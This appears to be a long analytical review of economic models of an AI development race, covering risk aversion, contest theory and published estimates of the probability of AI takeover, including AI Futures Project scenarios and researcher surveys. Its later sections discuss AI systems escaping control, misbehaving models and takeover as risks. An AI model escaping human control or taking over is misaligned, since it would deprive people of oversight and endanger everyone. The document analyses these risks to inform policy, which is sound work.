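Gan's labs have linear utility. Suppose instead that a lab's utility is the square root of what it ends up with. The winner's four units are then worth 2, a loser's one unit is worth 1, and a catastrophe is still worth 0. Winning adds only 1 to what every surviving lab gets anyway, so the prize's share falls from

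π = 3 / (3 + 3 × 1) = 0.50

to

π = 1 / (1 + 3 × 1) = 0.25

The contest part of the hurdle falls from 7.5 to 3.75 percent a month, and the whole hurdle from 8.25 to 4.5. The formula contains κ and π only as a product, so halving π has the same effect as halving κ. Gan reports that case as a contest half as decisive. Labs put about 8 percent of their compute into research and take 29 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 49 percent. (This assumes that risk-averse labs discount future utility at the rate at which Gan's labs discount money.)

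With stronger risk aversion, where utility is x^ρ and ρ is 0.1, π falls further, to about 0.05, and the hurdle falls to about 1.5 percent a month. This hurdle is between the one without the contest and the one without the hazard externality, so the probability of catastrophe must be between 12 and 33 percent. As in the earlier examples, risk aversion would have no effect if losers ended up with nothing, because π would then be 1.

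The best common rule stays the same because it doesn't depend on how much more the winner gets. With square-root utility, the rule is worth about 1.7 times as much to each lab as the race, down from 3.3 times. The race between risk-averse labs is less destructive even without a rule, but they still have good reason to want one.

However, Gan has no separate measurement of how decisive a lead is, and chose κ to match an assumed racing speed. If labs are already risk-averse and still put half their compute into research, a lead must be more decisive than Gan supposes. Matching that speed with π at 0.25 requires a κ of 0.15, so a one-year lead would multiply a lab's odds by about 6 instead of 2.5. The probability of catastrophe would then again be 75 percent.

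The 49 percent figure describes only what would happen if the labs in Gan's example became more risk-averse and nothing else changed. It doesn't imply that a real race is less dangerous because the people running it dislike risk, since that dislike would already have influenced the speed we see. To separate the effect of risk aversion from that of competition, we would need independent evidence of how much a lead of a few months improves a lab's chance of staying ahead.

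### Is a race between two labs the most dangerous kind?

In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe rises with the number of labs, from 53 percent with two to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. Each new lab is another rival to take the prize from. Gan also assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs, so when there are more labs, each causes a smaller share of the hazard and has less reason to be careful.

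*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion with a different kind of shared danger. Each competitor chooses how many restrictions to place on its technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology stronger, but if anyone's restrictions fall below an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Safety therefore depends only on the most reckless competitor's choice. A more careful competitor would weaken its own technology without making anyone safer, so all of them end up with the same restrictions, even if some care much less about winning.

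Let losing be worth 0, catastrophe −1 and winning w. A competitor's chance of winning is proportional to its strength raised to the power α, so a larger α makes a small advantage more decisive. If the risk rises in a straight line as restrictions are loosened, Polborn's formula for the safest equilibrium gives these odds of catastrophe:

α × w × (N − 1) / (N × (N + w))

The table shows the probability of catastrophe for two values of α when winning is a tenth as good as catastrophe is bad (w = 0.1). A competitor whose technology is 10 percent stronger than a single rival's has odds of winning of 1.3 to 1 when α is 3 and about 17 to 1 when α is 30.

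| Competitors | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |

All of the danger here comes from adding a second developer, since a single developer would take no risk. In a larger field, a slight increase in strength is less likely to decide who wins, but the catastrophe it might cause is just as bad for the developer that causes it. Polborn proves that the danger is greatest with two developers whenever the gain from winning is no larger than the loss from catastrophe.

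These are the safest equilibria. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because a competitor gains nothing by keeping its own restrictions if everyone else has dropped all of theirs. When α is high enough, it is the only equilibrium, even if the competitors care very little about winning.

Risk aversion greatly reduces the probability of catastrophe in this model. If a winner has four units, a loser one and the victims of a catastrophe none, then w is 3 with linear utility, 1 with square-root utility and about 0.15 when ρ is 0.1. With two competitors and α at 3, the probability of catastrophe is 47, 33 and 9 percent respectively. Nobody has measured α, or κ in Gan's model.

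Polborn and Gan disagree about the effect of adding labs mainly because they combine the labs' dangers differently. In Polborn's model, which has a single threshold, a competitor at the frontier bears the full risk of going further, however many rivals it has. In Gan's model, each lab's part of the hazard shrinks as others join. When Gan instead gives every lab a fixed hazard, the contest part of the hurdle is highest with three labs and falls beyond that, so labs in a crowded field may slow down. The total risk still rises with the number of labs, at least up to five, because a catastrophe can start in more places.

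### Racing for something not worth having

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes doom but delays the AGI's arrival.

When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. More competitors usually raise the risk in the 2013 model too.

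Reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that gets there only while the number of firms is below a critical size. Above that size the expected value is negative, yet the firms keep racing. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda explaining that a firm will suffer the catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

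Suppose a firm values reaching AGI first without catastrophe at 1, losing to a rival who avoids catastrophe at 0, and catastrophe at −4. At a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, reaching AGI first is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25. If more firms join and the risk rises to 30 percent, reaching it first is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, which is still better than the −1.2 from letting a rival get there first at the same risk.

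Tan calls this position the suicide region. Tan takes the risk of misalignment as given, while here the firms create it by how they divide their resources. A race that began as a reasonable bet can therefore become a bad one just because more firms have joined.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above the critical size. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster, so limits on computing power could backfire. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

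Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about restraint by a single firm. If one firm can credibly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. They also see a role for a cautious public project that would encourage private firms to take more care. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a firm may call for regulation out of self-interest, since rules that bind everyone would relieve it of the pressure to sacrifice safety. That would explain why an AI company might ask for limits on the race even as it spends billions of dollars competing.

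## Race models with risk-averse competitors

Most of the race models so far assume linear utility, and concavity was added only afterward by altering their payoffs. The economist Charles Jones starts with concave utility, but he models a single decision-maker without rivals. His model shows how much risk a fairly ordinary attitude to wealth and death would justify, which gives us a baseline for judging the risk taken in a race.

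### One decision-maker who trades growth for risk

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, published in a journal in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*, imagines a society that can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. Being dead has a utility of 0, and being alive with consumption c has a utility of

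u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

or ū + log c if γ is 1. Here γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, and a higher γ means more concave utility. The utility x^ρ in earlier examples has a coefficient of 1 − ρ, so even the very cautious competitor with ρ = 0.1 had a γ of only 0.9. Jones considers values of 1 and above, which are common in economics.

The constant ū measures how good it is to be alive at all, and Jones sets it from the risks people accept in ordinary life. American estimates put the value of a 40-year-old's life at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each remaining year, which is about six times an average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. If today's consumption is set to 1, ū is 6 for logarithmic utility and 7 when γ is 2.

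Society should keep using the AI as long as the yearly percentage growth in utility exceeds the yearly risk of extinction. In Jones's terms, society should stop when a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption, where g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. With these numbers, g/δ is 10.

| γ | Years of use | Growth in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
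| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

In an article by the Stanford institute SIEPR, Jones called it surprising that accepting a one-in-three chance of killing everyone could be optimal. The result also depends heavily on the assumed yearly risk. If that risk is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ is 5, which is less than the current value of a year of life, and society should never switch the AI on under any of these utility functions.

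The acceptable risk drops sharply between γ = 1 and γ = 2 because utility becomes bounded. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and enough wealth can justify any risk short of certain death. When γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. Life today is worth 6 and no amount of wealth can make it worth more than 7, so even infinite consumption would justify at most a one-in-seven risk. A fuller version of the model, which includes the growth that would have happened without AI, lowers this limit to about 7 percent.

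These are the preferences of a planner acting for everyone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses the same family of utility functions but warns that a few people with exceptionally low risk aversion may make the actual decision. It suggests that values of γ at or below 1 could partly represent this possibility.

### What a certain winner should risk

The table applies Jones's utility function to a competitor that is sure to win the race and is deciding whether to accept a guaranteed share instead. It assumes that winning would bring twice the consumption that the share would, and shows how the break-even risk against a deal varies with how rich the share would make the competitor. These are original calculations, with ū chosen each time so that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption.

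| Consumption with the share → after winning (today = 1) | Linear | Logarithmic | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 14% | 10% | 7.7% |
| 10 → 20 | 40% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| 100 → 200 | 49% | 6.1% | 0.07% |

At today's living standards, the three competitors don't differ very much. In a world a hundred times richer, the linear competitor would accept a nearly 50 percent chance of death to double its consumption, while the one with γ = 2 would refuse any risk above about 1 in 1,400. So the argument from abundance is far stronger with bounded utility than with the logarithmic utility Drexler uses. With linear utility, abundance makes a competitor accept more risk, because its life is worth about six years of consumption now but hardly more than one year once it is rich.

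Jones regards longer life as the main exception. When γ is 2, the one-time extinction risk worth taking rises from 4.9 to 29 percent if AI halves the ordinary death rate as well as speeding up growth. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and the loss from extinction is also measured in years of life.

The prospect of longer life matters for a deal to stop building AI, because that deal would give up the extra years. It matters much less for a deal to share AI's benefits, because medical advances would presumably reach both sides. Longevity would be a reason to refuse such a deal only if the winner kept the cures for itself. In that case, if winning meant living twice as long, the break-even risk would be at least 50 percent, however concave the utility of consumption was.

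### The same utility function in a race

Models that combine a race with this kind of utility are rare. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh mention a 2024 analysis of how to regulate AI firms that differ in risk aversion, but that analysis doesn't include competition between the firms. The most direct attempt is Timothy Currie's, which adds Jones's treatment of growth and risk to the public-information race model of Armstrong and colleagues. It is an incomplete student draft dated February 2026, so its results need checking.

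Two teams choose how much AI to use, and the team that uses more AI wins, after allowing for the leader's head start. Currie bases the loser's treatment loosely on the Second World War. By 1980, Japan's income per head was about 77 percent of the American level, which suggests that a winner may leave a defeated rival quite well off. In the main example, the loser gets 70 percent of the winner's consumption, and the head start is worth 1.8 units of AI use.

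With logarithmic utility, 40 units of AI use is best for both teams, the same figure as Jones's 40 years. Currie finds that the leader uses 139 units in the race. The chance of survival is 67 percent at the optimum and 25 percent in the race (misprinted in the draft as 0.67 and 0.25 percent).

To see where the 139 comes from, let v be the utility of living with the winner's consumption. Losing costs 0.36 units of utility, since the logarithm of 0.7 is −0.36. Overtaking the leader takes another 1.8 units of AI use, each with about a 1 percent risk, so it multiplies the chance of survival by 0.982. The trailing team is indifferent between overtaking and losing when

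0.982 × v = v − 0.36

which gives a v of about 20. Life today is worth 6 and each unit of AI use adds 0.1, so v reaches 20 at about 140 units. The leader has to go that far before its rival will let it win.

### The overtaker's extra growth

The left side of that equation seems to leave something out. Under the draft's own rules, AI use makes its user richer. A team that overtakes by using 1.8 more units would also have about 20 percent more consumption than the leader would have had, which is worth another 0.18 units of utility. The condition should then be

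0.982 × (v + 0.18) = v − 0.36

and v comes to about 30. The leader must use 239 units of AI to deter its rival, and the chance of survival is 9 percent instead of 25. Each team's expected utility falls from the draft's 4.9 to 2.7, against 6 if neither had used AI at all.

The draft's figure of 140 is right in one case. A later part of the thesis considers a trailing team that starts out poorer because it is behind in AI. If it is poorer by exactly the growth that 1.8 units of AI would have brought, about 16 percent, overtaking only raises its consumption to what the leader's would have been, so the extra 0.18 disappears. (The draft adds the head start to its earlier answer in this case, which repeats the omission.) In the main example, the teams start out equally rich, so the correction applies.

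The same correction applies to higher coefficients. In the next table, the race figures are original calculations that include the extra growth, and the optimum figures follow Jones.

| γ | AI use at the optimum | Survival at the optimum | AI use in the race | Survival in the race | Expected utility of the race (no AI = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 67% | 239 | 9% | 2.7 |
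| 2 | 4.5 | 96% | 15.8 | 85% | 5.8 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 98% | 8.8 | 92% | 5.9 |

More concave utility removes most of the danger. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the race ends in disaster 14.6 percent of the time instead of 91 percent. But that is still more than three times the 4.4 percent risk without competition, and each team still does worse than if nobody had built AI.

The correction also changes how big a lead has to be before the leader can safely do what is best for both. Currie puts this at 3.6 units of AI use. With the extra growth included, it is about 29 units under logarithmic utility, enough AI to multiply consumption 19-fold, and about 11 units when γ is 2. At the optimum, a little more AI does as much good as harm, so a team that overshoots it slightly to get in front loses almost nothing and gains the whole advantage of winning. Asking a leader to stop at the ideal point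 would raise the same problem in any race where going faster also brings benefits.

### When more danger makes a race safer

Currie finds that a more dangerous technology can make the teams more likely to survive. In the corrected logarithmic example, the chance of survival is 9 percent when each unit of AI use carries about a 1 percent risk, and 17 percent when the risk per unit is 2 percent. At 5 percent, the chance of survival is 97 percent, because overtaking is so dangerous that the leader can deter its rival while using almost no AI.

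In Tan's model, a worse disaster doesn't discourage a competitor from going first, because the competitor would face the same disaster by following. In the model with risk-averse competitors, the trailing team has to add risk to win, so a worse disaster does discourage it. Currie points out that this deterrent works only if the teams know how dangerous the technology is, and that when risks are very high, someone is more likely to badly underestimate them.

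In this model, the extra risk from overtaking is the same percentage however much AI the leader uses. The rival gives up only because both teams get richer and value their lives more compared with the prize. Currie expects that in a real race, overtaking would become more dangerous as AI advanced. If so, a leader could deter its rival sooner.

A second model in the thesis gives each team separate budgets for capability and safety, with γ set to 1.5. The leader can discourage its rival by building AI faster, so that the rival must spend more to overtake it, or by spending more on safety, so that the rival has less to fear from losing. A leader that wants to go slowly has to spend heavily on safety to keep the rival from racing. Spending on both capability and safety can be higher than would be best for the two teams together.

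### Two other races with the same preferences

Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* follow a stopping rule similar to Jones's. They keep advancing until the percentage gain in profit from going further falls to the hazard rate. Fudenberg and Koh stress that competition leads firms to take too much risk even when they are patient and have linear utility.

As in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, square-root utility halves the hazard at which a firm should stop. In the earlier example, the limit for competing firms falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the chance of disaster up to that point falls from 78 to 39 percent. A firm without a rival for market share would stop at once, because the initial hazard already exceeds its limit.

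Risk aversion has a much bigger effect in Polborn's model, in which disaster strikes if anyone loosens restrictions too far. Suppose two competitors will both be rich whoever wins, with the winner consuming 200 times today's level and the loser 100 times. With α at 3, as before, Polborn's formula and Jones's utility function give a 33 percent chance of disaster under linear utility, 4.5 percent under logarithmic utility and 0.05 percent when γ is 2. Raising α to 30, which makes a small advantage far more decisive, increases the chance when γ is 2 to only 0.5 percent.

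Currie's race is much more dangerous than Polborn's, even for competitors with the same preferences, because Currie's teams start at today's living standards and can become rich only by risking disaster. Polborn's competitors are already certain to be rich if they avoid disaster, so they have little to gain from being reckless. Abundance therefore makes risk-averse competitors careful when they are assured of it, but does little to reduce the danger when they must race to get it.

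### What contest theory says about risk aversion

Economists have studied risk aversion in ordinary contests, such as lobbying and patent races, for decades. Participants in a contest spend money or effort to improve their chances of winning a prize, and the losers don't recover what they spent.

*Risk aversion and prudence in contests* (Sahm, 2017) explains why the effect of risk aversion on contest spending is unclear. Spending on a contest is like buying lottery tickets. Each ticket turns safe money into a gamble, which gives a more risk-averse person a reason to buy fewer. Economists call this the gambling effect. But buying more tickets also makes losing less likely, and a risk-averse person especially wants to avoid losing. Economists call this self-protection. *Risk Aversion in Rent-Seeking and Rent-Augmenting Games* (Konrad and Schlesinger, 1997) shows that either effect can be stronger.

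Prudence usually decides between them. In this literature, prudence means preferring to face a given gamble when one is richer. A prudent person is reluctant to spend money on a contest because it would leave them poorer if they lost. Sahm proves that when two identical participants become more risk-averse, they spend less as long as they also become more prudent in a certain sense. That condition holds for a change from linear to logarithmic utility, or from logarithmic utility to a γ of 2. Without prudence, risk aversion may make no difference. In one of Sahm's examples, a risk-averse participant without prudence spends the same amount as a rival with linear utility.

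Experiments mostly agree. Sahm reports that in most of them, risk-averse people spend significantly less.

The effect of risk aversion also depends on who bears the loss from extra effort. In *Risk Aversion in Contests*, Skaperdas and Gan (1995) found that more risk-averse participants always have the better chance of winning under limited liability, which caps what a participant can lose. A loser can't lose any more by trying harder, so extra effort reduces only the winner's payoff, and the winner can bear the reduction. Liu, Rettenmaier and colleagues (2017), in *Risk and Risk Aversion Effects in Contests with Contingent Payments*, study contests where what participants pay depends on the result.

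In an original example of the reversal, two people with $100 each compete for another $100, and each person's chance of winning is their share of the total spending.

| Who pays | Each spends with linear utility | Each spends with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| Winner and loser | $25 | $22.40 |
| Only the winner | $33.30 | $38.60 |

### Where the cost of haste falls

These results don't carry over directly to an AI race, because much of the cost of haste is a higher chance of disaster instead of money. Let a safe win be worth 1 and disaster 0. Suppose a little more haste raises a competitor's chance of winning by a small amount Δp and the risk of shared catastrophe by Δq. The haste is worthwhile if

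(1 − q) × Δp × (1 − u_L) > Δq × [p + (1 − p) × u_L]

The left side is the gain from winning more often, and the right side is what the competitor would lose in a disaster. By the general concavity argument, a more risk-averse competitor puts a higher value on a safe loss, u_L, which makes the left side smaller and the right side larger. The competitor therefore hurries less, regardless of its prudence.

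The effect of risk aversion is no longer ambiguous when competitors share a risk of catastrophe. Losing is the worst outcome in a lottery, and buying tickets makes it less likely. In an AI race, catastrophe is worse than losing safely, and a competitor that speeds up to avoid losing makes catastrophe more likely. The effect becomes ambiguous again if the competitor considers losing worse than catastrophe.

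*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues instead that risk aversion makes a race more intense. It says competitors see falling behind as a certain and immediate catastrophe and the disaster from racing as only a future possibility, so cautious competitors race to avoid the certain loss. But risking a disaster to avoid a smaller certain loss is risk-seeking, not risk-averse. The argument works only if competitors think losing is about as bad as the disaster or worse, and in that case that belief is their reason to race.

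A rushed system might also be harmless but less useful, so that the winner gets a smaller prize. This resembles the contest where only the winner pays, in which a risk-averse competitor tries harder. So the effect of risk aversion on a lab depends partly on what the lab believes about safety. Risk aversion is a reason to hurry if the lab expects a rushed AI to be merely less useful, but a reason to slow down if it fears that the AI could escape control.

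Spending on computing power is closer to an ordinary contest, because a developer pays for its chips whether it wins or loses. Theory and most experiments suggest that risk-averse competitors would spend somewhat less here, although the reduction in the example above is only about 10 percent.

Safety research has no exact counterpart in these models. Konrad and Schlesinger find that risk aversion always reduces spending that makes the prize bigger, because the money is wasted if somebody else wins. But safety research that rivals can also use is more like insurance than a bigger prize, because it protects a lab even when it loses. Their finding therefore doesn't imply that cautious labs would neglect safety.

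*The Power of Money* (Schroyen and Treich, 2016) points out that greater wealth makes effort less of a sacrifice for a contestant but also makes winning less valuable, so the overall effect depends on the contest. These two effects no longer conflict if competing means risking death. When γ is at least 1, a richer competitor gains less from winning, relative to the value of its life, and has more to lose. This supports Currie's view that poorer competitors race harder.

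### When only one side is cautious

Real competitors are unlikely to be equally risk-averse. *Contests as Selection Mechanisms* finds that in ordinary contests, greater risk aversion lowers a participant's chance of winning unless it already has a large advantage. A less able but bolder rival can be more likely to win if the prize is big enough. A laboratory experiment confirmed both predictions.

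When a disaster would hit both sides, the bolder side's choices also endanger the cautious one. In Polborn's model, the competitor that cares most about winning determines the level of risk for everyone. In the example with two very rich competitors, the chance of disaster is 0.05 percent if both have a risk-aversion coefficient of 2. If one of them has linear utility instead, the chance is 33 percent, the same as if both did.

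## How likely the catastrophe is, and how much racing adds

A break-even risk is useful only if we have some idea of the actual risk. We need to know the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and the chance that catastrophe happens even if competitors slow down. The difference is the risk that racing adds. Most published estimates give neither number, because they average over futures with and without a race. For example, someone who puts the total risk at 20 percent may think a race is 50 percent likely and would carry a 40 percent risk, and that development without a race would be safe.

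### Estimates with and without a race

In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover over 18 months, in a worked example, at 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent under a safety-case regime. Under that regime, independent assessors with employee-level access estimate each company's risk, and the government caps it. Gan's model later adopted the same 18-month period.

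The regime helps mainly by allowing more time late in the process, when the danger is greatest and AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research. A cap on risk also rewards a company for withdrawing a model that misbehaves, or for choosing a less efficient design that people can monitor. The risk doesn't fall below 40 percent because only the United States slows down, and it still has to stay ahead of China. The group estimates the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, since much of its progress comes from copying their models and algorithms.

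The group offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and doesn't derive them. A 75 percent chance of takeover also doesn't mean a 75 percent chance of extinction, because takeover is hard to define. It might begin when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data center, or much later, when more than a billion people are dead.

The regime might also fail, in which case the risk could stay much closer to 75 percent. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover 2026), a post on the group's own blog, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on ad hoc judgment while companies pressed them to approve their models.

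AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a policy scenario from July 2026, compares more options. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, summarizes estimates by Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, for plans that begin in early 2029:

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI capable of takeover | Risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 75% |
| Leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 60% |
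| United States regulates its own companies | 1.5 years | 55% |
| United States sabotages China's program to gain time | 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| United States and China agree on a verified slowdown | 6 years | 28% |

Lifland estimates that racing adds 47 percentage points to the risk of AI takeover compared with a verified slowdown, but only 15 compared with a leader that spends some of its lead. He has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that the verified slowdown is much better than the other plans in the table. Even that plan leaves a 28 percent risk, whereas many race models treat a deal as safe. Avoiding takeover doesn't guarantee a good result either, as Lifland gives the race a 25 percent chance of avoiding takeover but only a 10 percent chance of leading to a great future.

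The scenario's authors also estimate how likely each plan is, with figures ranging from 25 to 50 percent for the race and from 3 to 15 percent for the verified slowdown. Weighting the risks in the table by the midpoints of these ranges gives an average of about 61 percent. Most surveys ask about this kind of total risk, which differs from both the 75 percent risk if there is a race and the 47 percentage points that racing adds.

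### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

AI researchers as a group give much lower figures. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a survey question asking for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The 1,321 who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high numbers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey used four versions of the question, and the median was 5 percent for three and 10 percent for the other.

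The newest survey in the series was conducted in December 2024 and published in 2026. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a web page that compiles estimates, lists a sample of 1,580 researchers and a figure of 10 percent, with no deadline. One version of the 2023 question also had a median of 10 percent, so this doesn't show that researchers had become more worried. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a more recent survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. That result doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is, because a researcher could favor a slowdown at a 5 percent risk or a 50 percent one.

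Forecasters with strong records on other subjects have been even less worried. Globaia lists results from a 2022 tournament in which these "superforecasters" put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while AI experts put it at 3 percent. Extinction is a narrower outcome than takeover, and the tournament predates the rapid progress of the past few years.

Estimates depend heavily on who answers and how the question is asked. When the organizers of a Harvard event on AI risk asked their audience a version of the 2023 question, the mean answer was 50.5 percent, probably because worried people are more likely to attend. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a University College London survey with open-ended questions, in which 3 percent of researchers expressed that worry. But a researcher who puts the chance of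 catastrophe at 5 percent might well mention something else first. None of these figures measures how much the risk would change if developers stopped racing.

### Figures from people who build AI

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects individuals' estimates of the probability of "doom" from AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has given 10 to 25 percent and Elon Musk of xAI 10 to 30 percent, while Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has given less than 0.01 percent. These people don't all mean the same thing by "doom," which can refer to extinction, permanent disempowerment or any existential catastrophe.

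*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's figure is closer than most to the q of the race models because it includes that condition, but there is no matching figure for a world that does slow down.

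Warnings became more urgent in the fall of 2026. In September, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, as quoted in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). By November, he thought AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

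### Does competition change precautions?

Racing adds risk only if competitors would be more careful without it. Much of the evidence that they would comes from people inside the companies. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which states that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. In September, The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported similar complaints. The people it quoted included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who called a 10 percent chance of extinction "ridiculously high."

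Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining shows that a competitor can take some precautions alone. But Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or slightly more if the model underestimates the effect, as Lifland suspects. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. In Gan's model, even if every lab finished three days later, the 75 percent probability of catastrophe would fall by only about 0.2 percentage points. Anthropic's delay may do more good than that, since neither calculation measures what the extra security and alignment work achieves.

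Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of every company. The race models predict this gap, because a company loses less by waiting if its rivals must wait too. However, Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment, so Anthropic may be trying out the idea before doing more. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, so investors didn't seem to mind, but one morning's trading is little evidence of what a longer delay would cost.

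*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the promise to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Models also support the view that the effect is small. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by only 37 days, because researchers would keep working with a model only slightly older.

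Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Neither waiting period would provide that much time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that gaining a year would require capping capability research at 15 percent of companies' computing power, and they doubt that a year would be enough to prevent a takeover.

This evidence shows that competitors feel pressure to hurry and that one company's restraint has been modest, but not how careful the same companies would be without rivals. Estimating how much risk racing adds therefore still requires judgment.

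### Which conclusions survive the disagreement

The break-even risks calculated earlier for racing against a deal assume that the deal itself is safe. If it isn't, the relevant risk is the fraction of a competitor's chance of avoiding catastrophe that racing would remove. In Lifland's estimates, racing cuts that chance from 72 to 25 percent, a relative loss of 65 percent.

The next table shows the largest loss a competitor should accept instead of a guaranteed half share. As before, utility is x^ρ, a disaster leaves nothing, and a loser keeps a quarter of what a winner would have.

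| ρ | Certain to win the race | Even odds of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 50% | 20% |
| 0.5 (square root) | 29% | 5.7% |
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 0.2% |

With Lifland's figures, every competitor in the table should take the deal, even one with linear utility that is certain to win. The same is true if a deal reduces the risk only from 75 to 40 percent, because racing would still reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 58 percent, from 60 to 25 percent.

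At lower estimates of the risk, whether to take a deal depends on the competitor. Suppose a race carries a 25 percent risk, the top of Amodei's range, and a deal would remove all of it. Competitors with even odds of winning should take the deal, but one that is certain to win should take it only if its ρ is 0.1. If the risk is 5 percent, the median in the 2023 survey, only the competitor with even odds and a ρ of 0.1 should take it. At that survey's mean of 16.2 percent, two more of the six competitors should.

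Bounded utility makes the deal attractive at much lower risks. In the earlier example, where winning raised consumption from 10 to 20 times today's level, the limit was 0.7 percent even for a competitor who was certain to win. That competitor should take the deal at any of the AI researchers' figures, but not at the superforecasters' 0.38 percent.

Estimates of the risk also imply different equilibria depending on how soon the danger arrives. In the earlier example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, racing was the only equilibrium when the hazard was below 5 percent a year, while above 10 percent a leader would slow down unilaterally if capabilities were visible. A 75 percent risk over 18 months corresponds to a hazard of about 92 percent a year, far above both cutoffs. A 10 percent risk spread evenly over a decade corresponds to only about 1 percent a year, which is below both.

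Tan's cancellation effect holds for any estimated risk of catastrophe below 100 percent. Whether the risk is 5 or 75 percent, leading is better against a rival that will race anyway with equally dangerous AI, provided that leading has no extra downside.

That changes if the competitor has to add risk to get ahead. Suppose a rival would spend part of its lead on safety, leaving a 60 percent risk, and the competitor could win instead by racing at a 75 percent risk. Racing breaks even if it adds 30 percentage points of risk with linear utility, 20 with square-root utility and 5 when ρ is 0.1. Here it adds 15 points, so only a competitor with a ρ of 0.1, the most risk-averse of the three, should let the careful rival win.

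### Why a pessimist may race too

Two countries can disagree sharply about the danger and still both race. In the earlier two-country game with linear utility, a country that puts the risk from racing at 5 percent should accelerate whatever its rival does, because the game becomes a stag hunt only when that risk exceeds 26 percent.

Suppose the other country accepts Lifland's estimates of 75 percent for a race and 28 percent under mutual restraint. It should hold back if it is at least 19 percent confident that its rival will do the same. But if it knows its rival is the optimist, it can't be even that confident, so it accelerates too.

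People who are very worried about AI reason in a similar way. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China. But if talks fail and China seems determined to race, Lifland would have American companies resume as slowly as they can without losing. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) also prefers a global pause, but opposes demands that careful companies stop regardless of what others do. If the race can't be stopped, Alexander wants those companies to pause together for as long as their joint lead allows, use the time for alignment research, and release superintelligence just before a less careful rival would.

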